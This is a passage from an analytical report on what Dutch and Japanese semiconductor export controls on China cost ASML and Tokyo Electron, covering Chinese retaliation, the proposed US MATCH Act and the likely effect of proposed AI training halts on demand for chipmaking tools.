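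ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales, the same share it predicted in January, but it has since raised its forecast for total sales from €34–39 billion to €44–45 billion. If the 20 per cent refers to total sales, expected sales to China have grown from about €7.3 billion to about €8.9 billion, more than ASML sold there in 2023. Eastmoney's *ASML预计2026年中国市场净销售额占比约20%* (2026) reports Dassen's explanation that the extra Chinese demand comes mainly from domestic logic-chip makers.

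By late 2026 ASML could not make enough machines to meet demand. It had a record quarter, with a profit of €5 billion (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*), and told investors that supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Some customers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030. A company with more orders than it can fill loses very little when it is forbidden to sell to one customer, because it can sell the machine to another.

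No minister could have counted on this in January 2023. The AI boom was only starting, and the low cost of the controls in later years owed a lot to luck. But ministers did know that ASML already had more orders than it could fill.

### What ASML would have sold without the controls

ASML's own estimate makes a rough calculation possible for 2024, the first full year of Dutch controls. Suppose the controls removed a fraction r of the sales ASML would otherwise have made in China. Its actual sales are then the remaining part, so:

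lost sales = actual sales × r ÷ (1 − r)

The low case counts only new machines, applies a 10 per cent reduction and assumes that ASML resold half of the restricted machines to customers elsewhere. The high case also counts servicing, applies a 15 per cent reduction and assumes that ASML resold none of them.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Actual sales to China in 2024 | €8.9 billion | €10.2 billion |
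| Share of potential sales removed (r) | 10% | 15% |
| Lost sales in China | €1.0 billion | €1.8 billion |
| Resold to other customers | €0.5 billion | nothing |
| Net loss of sales | €0.5 billion | €1.8 billion |
| Net loss as a share of ASML's total sales | 1.8% | 6.4% |

The estimate of lost sales depends most on whether ASML could have sold the blocked machines to other customers. In 2022 it could have found another buyer for almost any machine, so the loss would have been close to zero. In early 2024 it could not, because new orders in the first quarter were €3.6 billion, well below the €5.4 billion analysts had expected. The high estimate is therefore more realistic for 2024 than for 2023 or 2025.

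Lost sales are also larger than lost profit, since ASML does not have to build a machine it cannot sell. At its 2024 gross margin of 51.3 per cent, the lost profit before overheads was between about €0.25 billion and €0.9 billion. ASML earned €9 billion from its operations that year. At the company's tax rate of 18.6 per cent, governments lost about €50 million to €170 million in tax on its profits, which is a small loss for a country the size of the Netherlands.

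The table leaves out sales that ASML gained because Chinese factories feared the controls. If even a tenth of the machines they bought in 2023 were bought for that reason, ASML gained about €0.6 billion in sales, more than the whole loss in the low case, although some of those purchases would have replaced later ones. The table also leaves out EUV machines, which ASML has never sold to China. If Chinese customers would have bought ten a year at the 2018 price of $150 million, counting those lost sales would roughly double the loss in the high case. However, that additional loss comes from the Dutch decision of 2019, and the 2023 controls did not add to it.

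### Evidence from share prices

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the New York Federal Reserve and elsewhere studied US firms whose Chinese customers Washington had placed under export controls. After the announcement, these suppliers' share prices were on average about 2.5 per cent lower than movements in the wider market would have predicted, a combined loss of some $130 billion. The suppliers afterwards also had lower profits, fewer employees and less bank lending.

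Dutch and Japanese firms probably lost less than these American suppliers did. The American suppliers lost particular customers, often for every product Washington controlled. ASML and Tokyo Electron lost sales of certain products but kept most of their Chinese customers. Investors did not treat the controls as lasting damage to ASML, whose share price more than doubled in the year to January 2026.

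ASML's share price has fallen on bad news from Washington, including by 11 per cent in July 2024. These falls reflect what investors feared further controls would cost, so they do not measure the cost of the controls the Dutch had already accepted.

### Gallium, germanium and the warnings to Japan

Both governments had worried about Chinese retaliation. The first measure came on 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules, when China's commerce ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August. China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium. According to Chinese customs figures, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands were the largest buyers of Chinese gallium in 2022.

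The ministry cited national security and named no country, much as the Dutch and Japanese governments had. The restrictions were very likely a response to the chip controls, given their timing and the choice of two chipmaking metals, but the American rules of October 2022 were probably as much the target as the Dutch and Japanese ones. The damage was modest. Chinese exports of both metals stopped in August, while sellers waited for licences, and then resumed.

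China retaliated more harshly against the United States than against the two allies that followed it. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced new rules on chipmaking tools, Beijing banned exports of gallium and germanium to American buyers. The Netherlands and Japan had both widened their own controls three months earlier, but Beijing did not extend the ban to them, perhaps because it wanted to keep them apart from Washington or because it needed their machines.

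Japan received more warnings than the Netherlands. In April 2023 the Chinese foreign minister, Qin Gang, told his Japanese counterpart that a blockade would only make China more determined to rely on itself. The following month the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, urged Nishimura to drop the controls. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that it feared losing access to minerals needed for cars. Japan widened its controls that month, and no comparable cut in minerals followed. The threat may still have influenced how far Japan was willing to go, especially on servicing.

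### Chinese measures with other causes

Several of China's other steps against Japan and the Netherlands had little to do with chipmaking tools. China banned Japanese seafood in August 2023, a month after the Japanese controls took effect, but the ban came the day Japan began releasing treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant.

In October 2025 China blocked exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese owner. European and Japanese carmakers soon ran short of parts. This was the most painful Chinese measure the Netherlands had faced. China was responding to the Dutch government, which had taken control of important decisions at Nexperia a few days earlier. The dispute was about who ran the company, and the 2023 export controls did not cause it.

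That same month China announced wide new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and lasers. The Edge Singapore reported that ASML, which needs rare earths for its machines, was preparing for disruption. Beijing was responding mainly to new American restrictions on Chinese companies, and it suspended the controls after Trump and Xi met, so ASML could have suffered from a dispute between two other governments. Its annual report now lists Chinese mineral controls among its risks, along with countermeasures that could leave it unable to obey both sides' laws.

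China's measures against Japan in early 2026 came from a dispute over Taiwan. In November 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is a legal condition for using its armed forces. On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and for any purpose that would strengthen it, and its commerce ministry cited her remarks as the reason. In February China barred 20 Japanese organisations, many of them in defence and shipbuilding, from receiving Chinese dual-use goods, and placed 20 more under closer scrutiny.

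One of these steps involved the chip industry directly. On 7 January China opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit silicon films. The investigation looks like part of the Taiwan dispute because it came a day after the export ban, but Beijing may also have chosen this product to support its own suppliers of chipmaking chemicals.

This leaves the export licences for gallium and germanium as the only Chinese measure affecting the Netherlands and Japan that was most likely a response to their chip controls, and the licences applied to every buyer. The silence and neutral wording the two governments had insisted on may have helped limit retaliation. Their importance as suppliers may also have helped, because Beijing has good reason not to provoke them into selling less until Chinese firms can replace ASML and Tokyo Electron.

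### The growth of Chinese rivals

The largest cost may still be to come. If the controls speed up China's development of its own chipmaking tools, Dutch and Japanese firms could lose Chinese sales even of tools that no government restricted, and later face Chinese competitors in other countries.

Rhodium Group found a run of 30 per cent growth rates among other Chinese toolmakers, but lithography is the hardest tool to copy. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, which people close to the project thought was realistic by 2030. China had been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, so the earlier Dutch decision did more to prompt this project than the 2023 controls did.

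Investors take the risk of Chinese competition seriously. In late July 2026, a rumour of a Chinese breakthrough in DUV lithography sent shares in ASML and Applied Materials down by about 7 per cent during the day, according to Huxiu. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told the state newspaper Global Times that he expects Chinese lithography machines to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030, though he had a strong incentive to be optimistic (Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

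ASML's managers play down the threat from Chinese competitors, at least under the present rules. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, thought in October 2026 that Chinese lithography makers had made little progress and lacked motivation. On the same day Dassen warned that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing machines. The two remarks are consistent if Chinese factories have little reason to buy inferior local machines while they can still buy ASML's. Both remarks also serve ASML's interest in persuading Washington to let it keep its Chinese customers.

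ASML's prices are better evidence about future competition than its managers' opinions are. It has just negotiated price increases with its main customers, which take effect from 2027. A company that expected a serious competitor within a few years might hesitate to raise prices, although these customers are mostly outside China and buy machines no Chinese firm can yet make. Chinese demand also looks strong enough to last, since Fouquet expects new factories there to support sales in 2027 and beyond.

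It is hard to tell how much of this competition the controls caused. China set up its national fund for the chip industry in 2014, nine years before the Dutch and Japanese acted, and would have supported local toolmakers anyway. But the controls gave Chinese factories, even those that had always preferred foreign tools, a stronger reason to buy local ones, because new foreign tools or spare parts for the ones they already had might never arrive.

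Japanese firms are probably more exposed than ASML to competition from Chinese toolmakers. Naura, AMEC and ACM Research already sell etching, deposition and cleaning tools to Chinese factories making ordinary chips, where Tokyo Electron and Screen have made much of their money since 2023. Japan also initially restricted exports of more of these tools than the Netherlands did. If Japanese firms lose the Chinese market over the next decade, they will lose far more sales than the licensing rules directly cost them, and Japanese ministers will struggle to prove whether the rules were to blame.

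## Later US requests that met resistance

The 2023 controls left ASML and Tokyo Electron with most of their Chinese business, but later US requests threatened much more of it. US officials asked both countries to stop their firms from maintaining machines that Chinese factories already owned, and in 2026 members of Congress proposed the MATCH Act, which would end nearly all sales to China's leading chipmakers. The responses to these requests are therefore a better test of how much lost business the two governments will accept.

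### Servicing machines already in China

ASML sold Chinese customers about €23 billion of machines from 2023 to 2025. A ban on servicing would gradually make those machines less useful, whereas an export ban cannot take them back. In spring 2024 Estevez said publicly that the US wanted allies to stop servicing key components. He was less concerned about parts that Chinese engineers could repair themselves.

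A Chinese factory could have kept running for a while after ASML's engineers left, using stored parts and its own staff. But its machines would have drifted out of adjustment, and the most advanced chips, which depend on multiple patterning, would probably have suffered first, which was the effect Washington wanted.

According to its accounts, ASML sold about €1.3 billion of servicing, parts and upgrades in China in 2024, just under 5 per cent of its worldwide sales. This is a rough measure of the money at stake. The indirect loss could have been larger, since a factory has less reason to buy a machine that its maker may not be allowed to repair.

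The Dutch government's response was partial. In late August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the government planned to let some of ASML's servicing licences for China lapse at the end of the year. The prime minister, Dick Schoof, said the next day that the talks would have to take account of ASML's economic interests, which he called extremely important. The licensing rules of September 2024 also allowed the government to stop work on the older immersion machines, but it never announced that it would use this power.

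ASML's later accounts suggest that the Dutch government mostly did not refuse licences for servicing in China. The company's income from servicing, parts and upgrades there was about €1.4 billion in 2025, slightly more than the year before. A broad refusal would have reduced that figure, although refusals at a few advanced factories might not show up in it.

Japan's answer is harder to trace. Tokyo announced no ban on maintenance when it widened its export controls in September 2024. In February 2025 Bloomberg reported that the new Trump administration had again asked Japan and the Netherlands to restrict maintenance by Tokyo Electron and ASML engineers, so it is unlikely that either country had already agreed.

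### What the MATCH Act would require

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would turn the request about servicing into a demand with a deadline and add much wider limits on sales. Under three versions from spring 2026, US officials would list the tools and factories that matter, ask allies to restrict both, and impose American rules on firms in any allied country that does not.

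The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), a draft dated 27 March, contains two separate restrictions. Under one, allies would have to stop selling "chokepoint" tools anywhere in China, except to existing factories that foreign companies own and run. Chokepoint tools are those that no Chinese firm makes in large numbers and to the standard of the market leader. The bill lists all DUV immersion machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", along with cobalt deposition equipment, tools for etching at very low temperatures, and tools for making the vertical connections between stacked chips. Tokyo Electron sells deposition and etching tools, so the bill matters to Japan for more than Nikon's immersion machines.

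The other restriction applies to almost anything a toolmaker might sell to particular Chinese factories. The March draft and the Senate bill cover every plant run by the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong or by the electronics company Huawei. They also cover Chinese toolmakers and firms with joint ventures or research agreements with any of these companies. ASML would be unable to sell SMIC even a dry lithography machine, which no Dutch rule controls, for a plant making ordinary chips.

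The March draft and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would require a licence for all servicing at the listed factories and direct officials to deny it. The definition of servicing covers installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether done on site or remotely.

Allies would have 150 days to adopt controls with "the same practical effect" as the American ones. Japan took 177 days after the January 2023 understanding to put its rules into force, and the Netherlands took 217. Both would therefore have to move faster, and on a much larger restriction. Officials could extend the deadline once, by 90 days, if an ally was taking verifiable steps to comply.

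If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend US jurisdiction to that country's tools. The bill would cover tools with any American content and, like the US rule of December 2024, any tool containing a chip made with American technology. It also offers a second route, restricting how foreign toolmakers may use essential American components. This would give Washington an unusually direct hold on ASML, which makes its DUV light sources in San Diego. An American official had hinted at such a cut-off during the EUV dispute, but it had never been a legal instruction.

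The version that went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April was softer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gave allies 240 days and replaced outright refusal of export licences with a presumption of denial. It also dropped Huawei and Hua Hong from the firms whose plants are all covered, although any advanced plant of theirs would still be covered.

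| | House draft, 27 March | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Export licences | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no standard in the main clause |
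| Firms with every plant covered | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years |

The substitute is stricter on servicing than its main clause suggests. A later clause requires officials to certify each year that servicing applications are reviewed "under the same standard" as exports, which would bring back the presumption of denial.

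This version is also harsher than the others in two ways that matter to the Dutch. First, it lists removing allies' existing licence exemptions as one way to apply American rules, so the two governments could lose the exemption of December 2024, probably the most valuable thing they had obtained. Second, if Washington lifted its rules after an ally complied, and that ally then weakened its controls through "licensing administration policies or practices", Washington would have to restore the rules within 60 days. The Dutch have relied on quiet, case-by-case decisions since 2023, so a few generous licences could bring the American rules back.

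The Senate bill gives allies somewhat more protection than the House versions. Officials would have to judge each country separately and certify that diplomacy had failed and that more delay would damage US security. The bill also describes an agreement, encouraged by "positive incentives", as the best path to alignment, but it offers no money and names no incentive. Under the House versions, if one country refused, the US could require licenses for servicing at the listed factories even from firms whose own country had complied. The Senate bill limits that penalty to the country that refused.

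### From the House committee to the defence bill

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors. The committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment had by then removed a blanket ban on low-temperature etching tools.

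The sponsors then tried to attach their bill to Congress's annual defence bill. Baumgartner's June amendment to the House defence bill kept the 240 days. It would also have required officials to consult allies when choosing the tools, and allowed officials to keep their findings about each country confidential (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Both changes would have suited governments that had insisted on secrecy in 2023.

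In July, Senate leaders put the bill into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, together with two bills on AI chips. American Compass describes the Senate text as stronger than the one the House committee passed. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reprinted by the office of Senator Jim Banks, took the package as a sign of broad support among senior senators. It also noted that the administration had not publicly taken a position and that the technology industry strongly opposed all three bills.

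The administration's silence differs from 2022, when the White House itself made the request. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the United States had not substantially updated its own chip controls since December 2024. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the administration had even allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips to China. A Dutch minister could fairly ask why ASML should give up sales while the president was relaxing US controls.

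The bill's prospects improved and then became doubtful again within a week in December. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding chip measures to the defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying Politico). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described his approval as the last one needed for three export-control bills, probably the same three as in July. But by 8 December Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 (IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026)). Gallego still expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so a delay would not mean that Congress had abandoned the idea.

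### The case for the bill

Supporters of the MATCH Act point out that American toolmakers may not sell or service many tools at advanced Chinese factories, while Dutch and Japanese firms often may. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Pete Ricketts' office, argues that allied firms have been supplying replacements for American tools as a result. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted there, complains that the United States has borne the burden of the controls while foreign suppliers "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment".

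They also argue that controls on particular companies are easy to evade. A restricted chipmaker can buy through a subsidiary or front company, and an inspector abroad may never learn where the machine ended up. A rule covering the whole country removes most of that problem, because it no longer matters who the buyer is.

Their security argument rests on China's continued dependence on allied chipmaking equipment. Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee, said that without these tools "China can't make their own chips", and probably could not for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China and the second-largest Japanese one. If advanced chips decide who leads in AI, and China cannot make them without allied machines, restricting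 those exports is the obvious step.

Supporters of the ultimatum think the US has tried polite requests for long enough. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank, presents the 150 days as time for allies to close the gap themselves. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also quoted by Ricketts' office, calls it prudent to try partnership first and then impose controls abroad. The servicing dispute supports their case, since two years of US requests had produced no announced ban.

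The security argument is stronger than the commercial one. Chinese chipmakers used older immersion machines, which the Dutch had left uncontrolled until 2024, to make their most advanced chips. Backfilling is a plausible complaint about Tokyo Electron's etching and deposition tools, but it makes little sense for lithography, where no American company would lose sales. Yet the April substitute forbids officials to extend the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technology leadership relative to allied firms, so a Dutch reader could reasonably suspect that the bill is partly about market share.

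### The Dutch and European response

The Dutch government objected more loudly as the defence bill approached. On 18 November it told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales was "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) described this as a formal rejection based on Dutch sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. By 26 November parliament was uniting in support of the company, according to *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026).

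Parliament then took the unusual step of writing directly to American lawmakers. According to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026), the letter dates from the start of December and mainly argues that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect. On 5 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten had called the bill "extremely unwise" and announced a direct appeal to Congress. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, interrupted a trade mission to the United Arab Emirates to travel to Washington for talks planned for 9 and 10 December. He and Jetten had promised to do "everything in their power" to have the proposal scrapped.

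The European Commission sided with the Dutch. In early December its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on each other. The Dutch had kept the EU out of the talks in 2022 but now had reason to welcome its support. However, the Commission cannot stop an American law and has announced no countermeasure.

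Far more money is at stake than in 2023. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That is most of what the company expects to sell in China in 2026, and roughly four times the high estimate of what export controls cost it in 2024.

The $9 billion is an upper limit, because the bill spares existing foreign-owned factories and ASML could still sell dry machines to Chinese plants not on the list. While demand exceeds its output, the company could probably also sell some of the blocked machines elsewhere. It would be harder to replace the servicing income or to win back Chinese customers forced to switch to local tools.

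Under the April substitute's chokepoint test, officials would review the controlled tools every year. They could lift controls on a tool outside the bill's fixed list once a Chinese firm made it in volume and to a comparable standard. A Dutch or Japanese company would therefore regain its Chinese market only when it faced a capable rival there. Supporters would answer that selling the tool before then helps China build that rival, because Chinese engineers can study it.

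China's own objections add little to the argument, because Beijing would benefit from a split between the allies whether or not the bill was wise. The Chinese embassy said in July that the bills would cause "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. *Dutch lobbying against MATCH Act shows pushback on US long-arm jurisdiction* (Chu, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese analyst who urges the EU to respond together.

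### Japan's quieter position

Japan has as much reason to object as the Netherlands, but its position is much less documented. In December, IO+ named Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron as firms the bill could affect, yet the only foreign objections it reported were Dutch and European. There is no known Japanese counterpart to Jetten's appeal or the Dutch parliament's letter.

Tokyo also said little in 2022 and then adopted broader controls than the Dutch. Silence may again mean that officials are bargaining in private or are less opposed to the bill. They may also be avoiding a public quarrel with Washington while Japan is in a dispute with China over Taiwan and depends on American protection. Or they may be letting the Dutch argue for changes, since any concession in the text would help Nikon as much as ASML. None of these explanations has direct evidence, so Japan's silence should not count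 as consent.

### Pax Silica

The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026, between the committee vote and the quarrel in November. The United States launched the group in December 2025 to coordinate AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan was among the first countries to sign its declaration, while the Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign.

The Dutch could join the group and still oppose the bill because the declaration is a political statement and did not oblige them to refuse any licences. Joining also addressed a weakness that China's measures on rare earths and Nexperia's chips had exposed in late 2025, since the Netherlands cannot secure alternative supplies alone.

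Judging by the timing, membership probably had a tactical use as well. A government inside an American-led group can present its objection as a disagreement over method, and "unacceptable between partners" is a more effective complaint from a country that has recently become a partner. If the Dutch hoped that joining would persuade Congress to soften the bill, the events of the next five months disappointed them.

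### Why the Dutch resisted

The MATCH Act would cost ASML a lot and overrule the Dutch government, so opposition to it cannot show which of these the Dutch mind more. Two smaller episodes help separate the two objections.

The servicing dispute is mainly evidence about cost. Although Washington was asking and The Hague would have kept control of the licences, the Dutch stopped short of a general refusal to license servicing, and Schoof openly named ASML's economic interests as a reason. The likely loss was around €1.3 billion a year, within the range of what the 2023 controls and the American limits together may have cost. The Dutch were therefore hesitating over a loss of a size they had arguably accepted before, perhaps because this time customers who had bought their machines legally would have been left without repairs.

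The September 2024 change to the rules for older immersion machines is evidence that the Dutch government wants control over its own export decisions. It was willing to write a stricter rule than the American one because doing so returned the decision to The Hague, at no expected cost to ASML. Sjoerdsma's statement that the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies export fits this record, though sovereignty is also a more dignified reason to give than protecting sales.

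Doubt about the security benefit seems less important. The government justified its 2024 controls by citing growing security risks and has not withdrawn that judgement. Parliament's argument that a near-total ban would weaken the allies' lead is serious, but ASML's managers, who have sales to protect, make nearly the same argument.

The remaining possibility is that the resistance is a bargaining tactic. The Dutch publicly refused in late 2022 but agreed within weeks, so their public refusals may not be final. Backing down would be more embarrassing this time because the prime minister, parliament and the European Commission are involved. But the bill they oppose has not passed, and Congress can still change its deadline, list of factories or servicing clause.

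The condition for acceptance used earlier, c < q·d + a + s, shows why loud opposition makes sense at this stage. If the bill became law, American rules would block much the same sales as matching Dutch rules, so d would be about equal to c. The condition then becomes:

c × (1 − q) < a + s

Suppose the restrictions would cost €7 billion a year, an invented figure. If q, the chance that Washington imposes them anyway, is 0.5, the alliance and the security gain together must be worth more than €3.5 billion to justify accepting now. If q is 0.9, they need to be worth only just over €0.7 billion. Once the rules are certain, refusing saves nothing, and a government that wants to control its own licences has a reason to comply.

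The Dutch therefore have good reason to oppose the bill while they can still lower q, whatever they intend to do if it passes. Jetten and Sjoerdsma have promised to try to stop it, but they have not said what the Netherlands would do in the 150 or 240 days after it passed.

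## What a training halt would cost the two countries

The MATCH Act would stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from selling to Chinese customers who want their machines. A training halt would hurt them by reducing demand, because chipmakers everywhere would need fewer machines if AI companies trained fewer models and ordered fewer chips. The loss would depend on which halt governments adopted, and the proposals of 2025 and 2026 range from a treaty lasting decades to a wait of two or three months.

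### What the proposals would limit

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025 that took about four times as many operations. Companies could keep running the models they already have, under monitoring.

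The draft is stricter about chipmaking tools than about chips. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, as long as inspectors tracked them. They could also freely trade tools for making other kinds of chips, but selling equipment for making AI chips, including lithography and deposition tools, would need the consent of an executive council. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. Scher and colleagues explain the stricter rule by noting that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make chips for many. A country could join, build up its factories and then leave. The council could also cap the yearly output of AI chips, leaving room to replace old ones and allow "modest expansion".

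Dutch ministers have spent four years trying to keep control over ASML's export licences. Under this draft, ASML would need approval from both Washington and Beijing to sell an EUV machine to an AI chip factory in South Korea. The council could admit countries with particular leverage over AI development, and ASML's monopoly would give the Netherlands a good claim to a seat, but the draft doesn't guarantee one.

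Other designs for a halt would burden toolmakers less. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that could either restrict the supply of hardware or regulate how data centres configure and use it. The second method would leave chipmakers freer to expand.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments would agree to a "verified slowdown", under which companies in several countries would still build stronger models, but slowly. Auditors in the chip factories would check that new chips went to monitored data centres, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The factories would stay open, so toolmakers' losses would depend on how fast the deal let computing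 grow.

The mildest plan comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause temporarily or at least slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). By September, Amodei wanted something narrower, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law for frontier AI companies.

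The law would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much stronger model to help improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A wait that short would hardly change a chipmaker's plans for new factories.

But in the same essay, Amodei also asks Congress to pass the MATCH Act, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The act could cost ASML a great deal, and for the Netherlands it would be by far the most expensive part of the plan.

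| | Training runs | AI chip sales | New tools and factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | Allowed between members, with tracking | US and Chinese consent for tools; possible cap on output |
| Plan A | Slowed and inspected | Tracked from the factory | Factories stay open, with auditors |
| Amodei's plan | Allowed, with a wait before a stronger model helps build the next | Export controls stay | No new limit except the MATCH Act |

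The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 is not in the table because it would not limit anything yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for help building tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, asks Washington to support an international effort to develop those tools.

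Only the MIRI treaty is a halt in the full sense, so the estimates below assume something close to it.

### How much AI computing goes to training

The same chips can train AI models or run them, so a halt would remove only the demand for training. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to run models and the other half for research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most of Anthropic's computing budget that year went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

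At the three companies Epoch AI compared, the final runs that produce finished models used less than half of research computing, and experiments probably used much of the rest. A ban on large runs alone would therefore leave much of the demand for research computing in place. The MIRI treaty would remove more of it because it also restricts research on better training methods.

The leading laboratories are also only part of the market. The five largest together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. By Epoch's median estimates, they used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, when Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million.

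If the share is 45 per cent and half of it goes to research and training, that half is just over a fifth of the world's AI computing. If everyone else uses a third of their computing in the same way, which is a guess, research and training take up about 40 per cent of the world total. Futurum (2026), a market-research firm, gives a similar figure, 41 per cent for training, but only for one small class of AI infrastructure. It expects training's share to fall to 28 per cent by 2030, which would make a later halt less costly relative to the rest of the AI market.

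AI's share of the demand for chipmaking tools is harder to find. ASML divides its sales into logic, memory and servicing, none of which corresponds to AI. EUV sales, which rose by €3.3 billion in 2025 to €11.6 billion, give a rough minimum. If AI accounted for all of that growth and none of the other EUV sales, its share of EUV sales would be 28 per cent.

The true share must be higher, because some of the machines sold in earlier years also went to factories making AI chips. In ASML's *Strategic report*, Fouquet writes that the company first expected AI to affect only some of its customers, but by the end of 2025 most of them were expanding because of it. The scenario below assumes that AI chips make up half of EUV factories' output. Phones and computers need chips from the same factories, so the share cannot be close to 100 per cent.

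### From fewer chips to fewer machines

The loss would begin with AI companies ordering fewer chips, partly because they could run models on the chips they had used for training. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. If its need for chips to run models grew that fast, it would use up the half of its chips freed by a halt in about six months. The largest uncertainty in the estimate is whether customers would lose interest in AI services that had stopped improving, which could keep orders low for years.

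Next, chipmakers would cut back their expansion plans. A chipmaker buys most of its new machines to add capacity, so a small drop in chip orders can cause a large drop in tool orders. Take a factory that can make 100 units a year and plans for 120. It needs machines for 20 more units. If orders come in 10 per cent below plan, at 108, it needs machines for only 8, and its tool purchases fall by 60 per cent. In general:

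fall in tool purchases = s × (1 + g) ÷ g

With planned capacity growth of 20 per cent, each percentage point by which chip orders fall short of the plan cuts tool purchases by 6 per cent.

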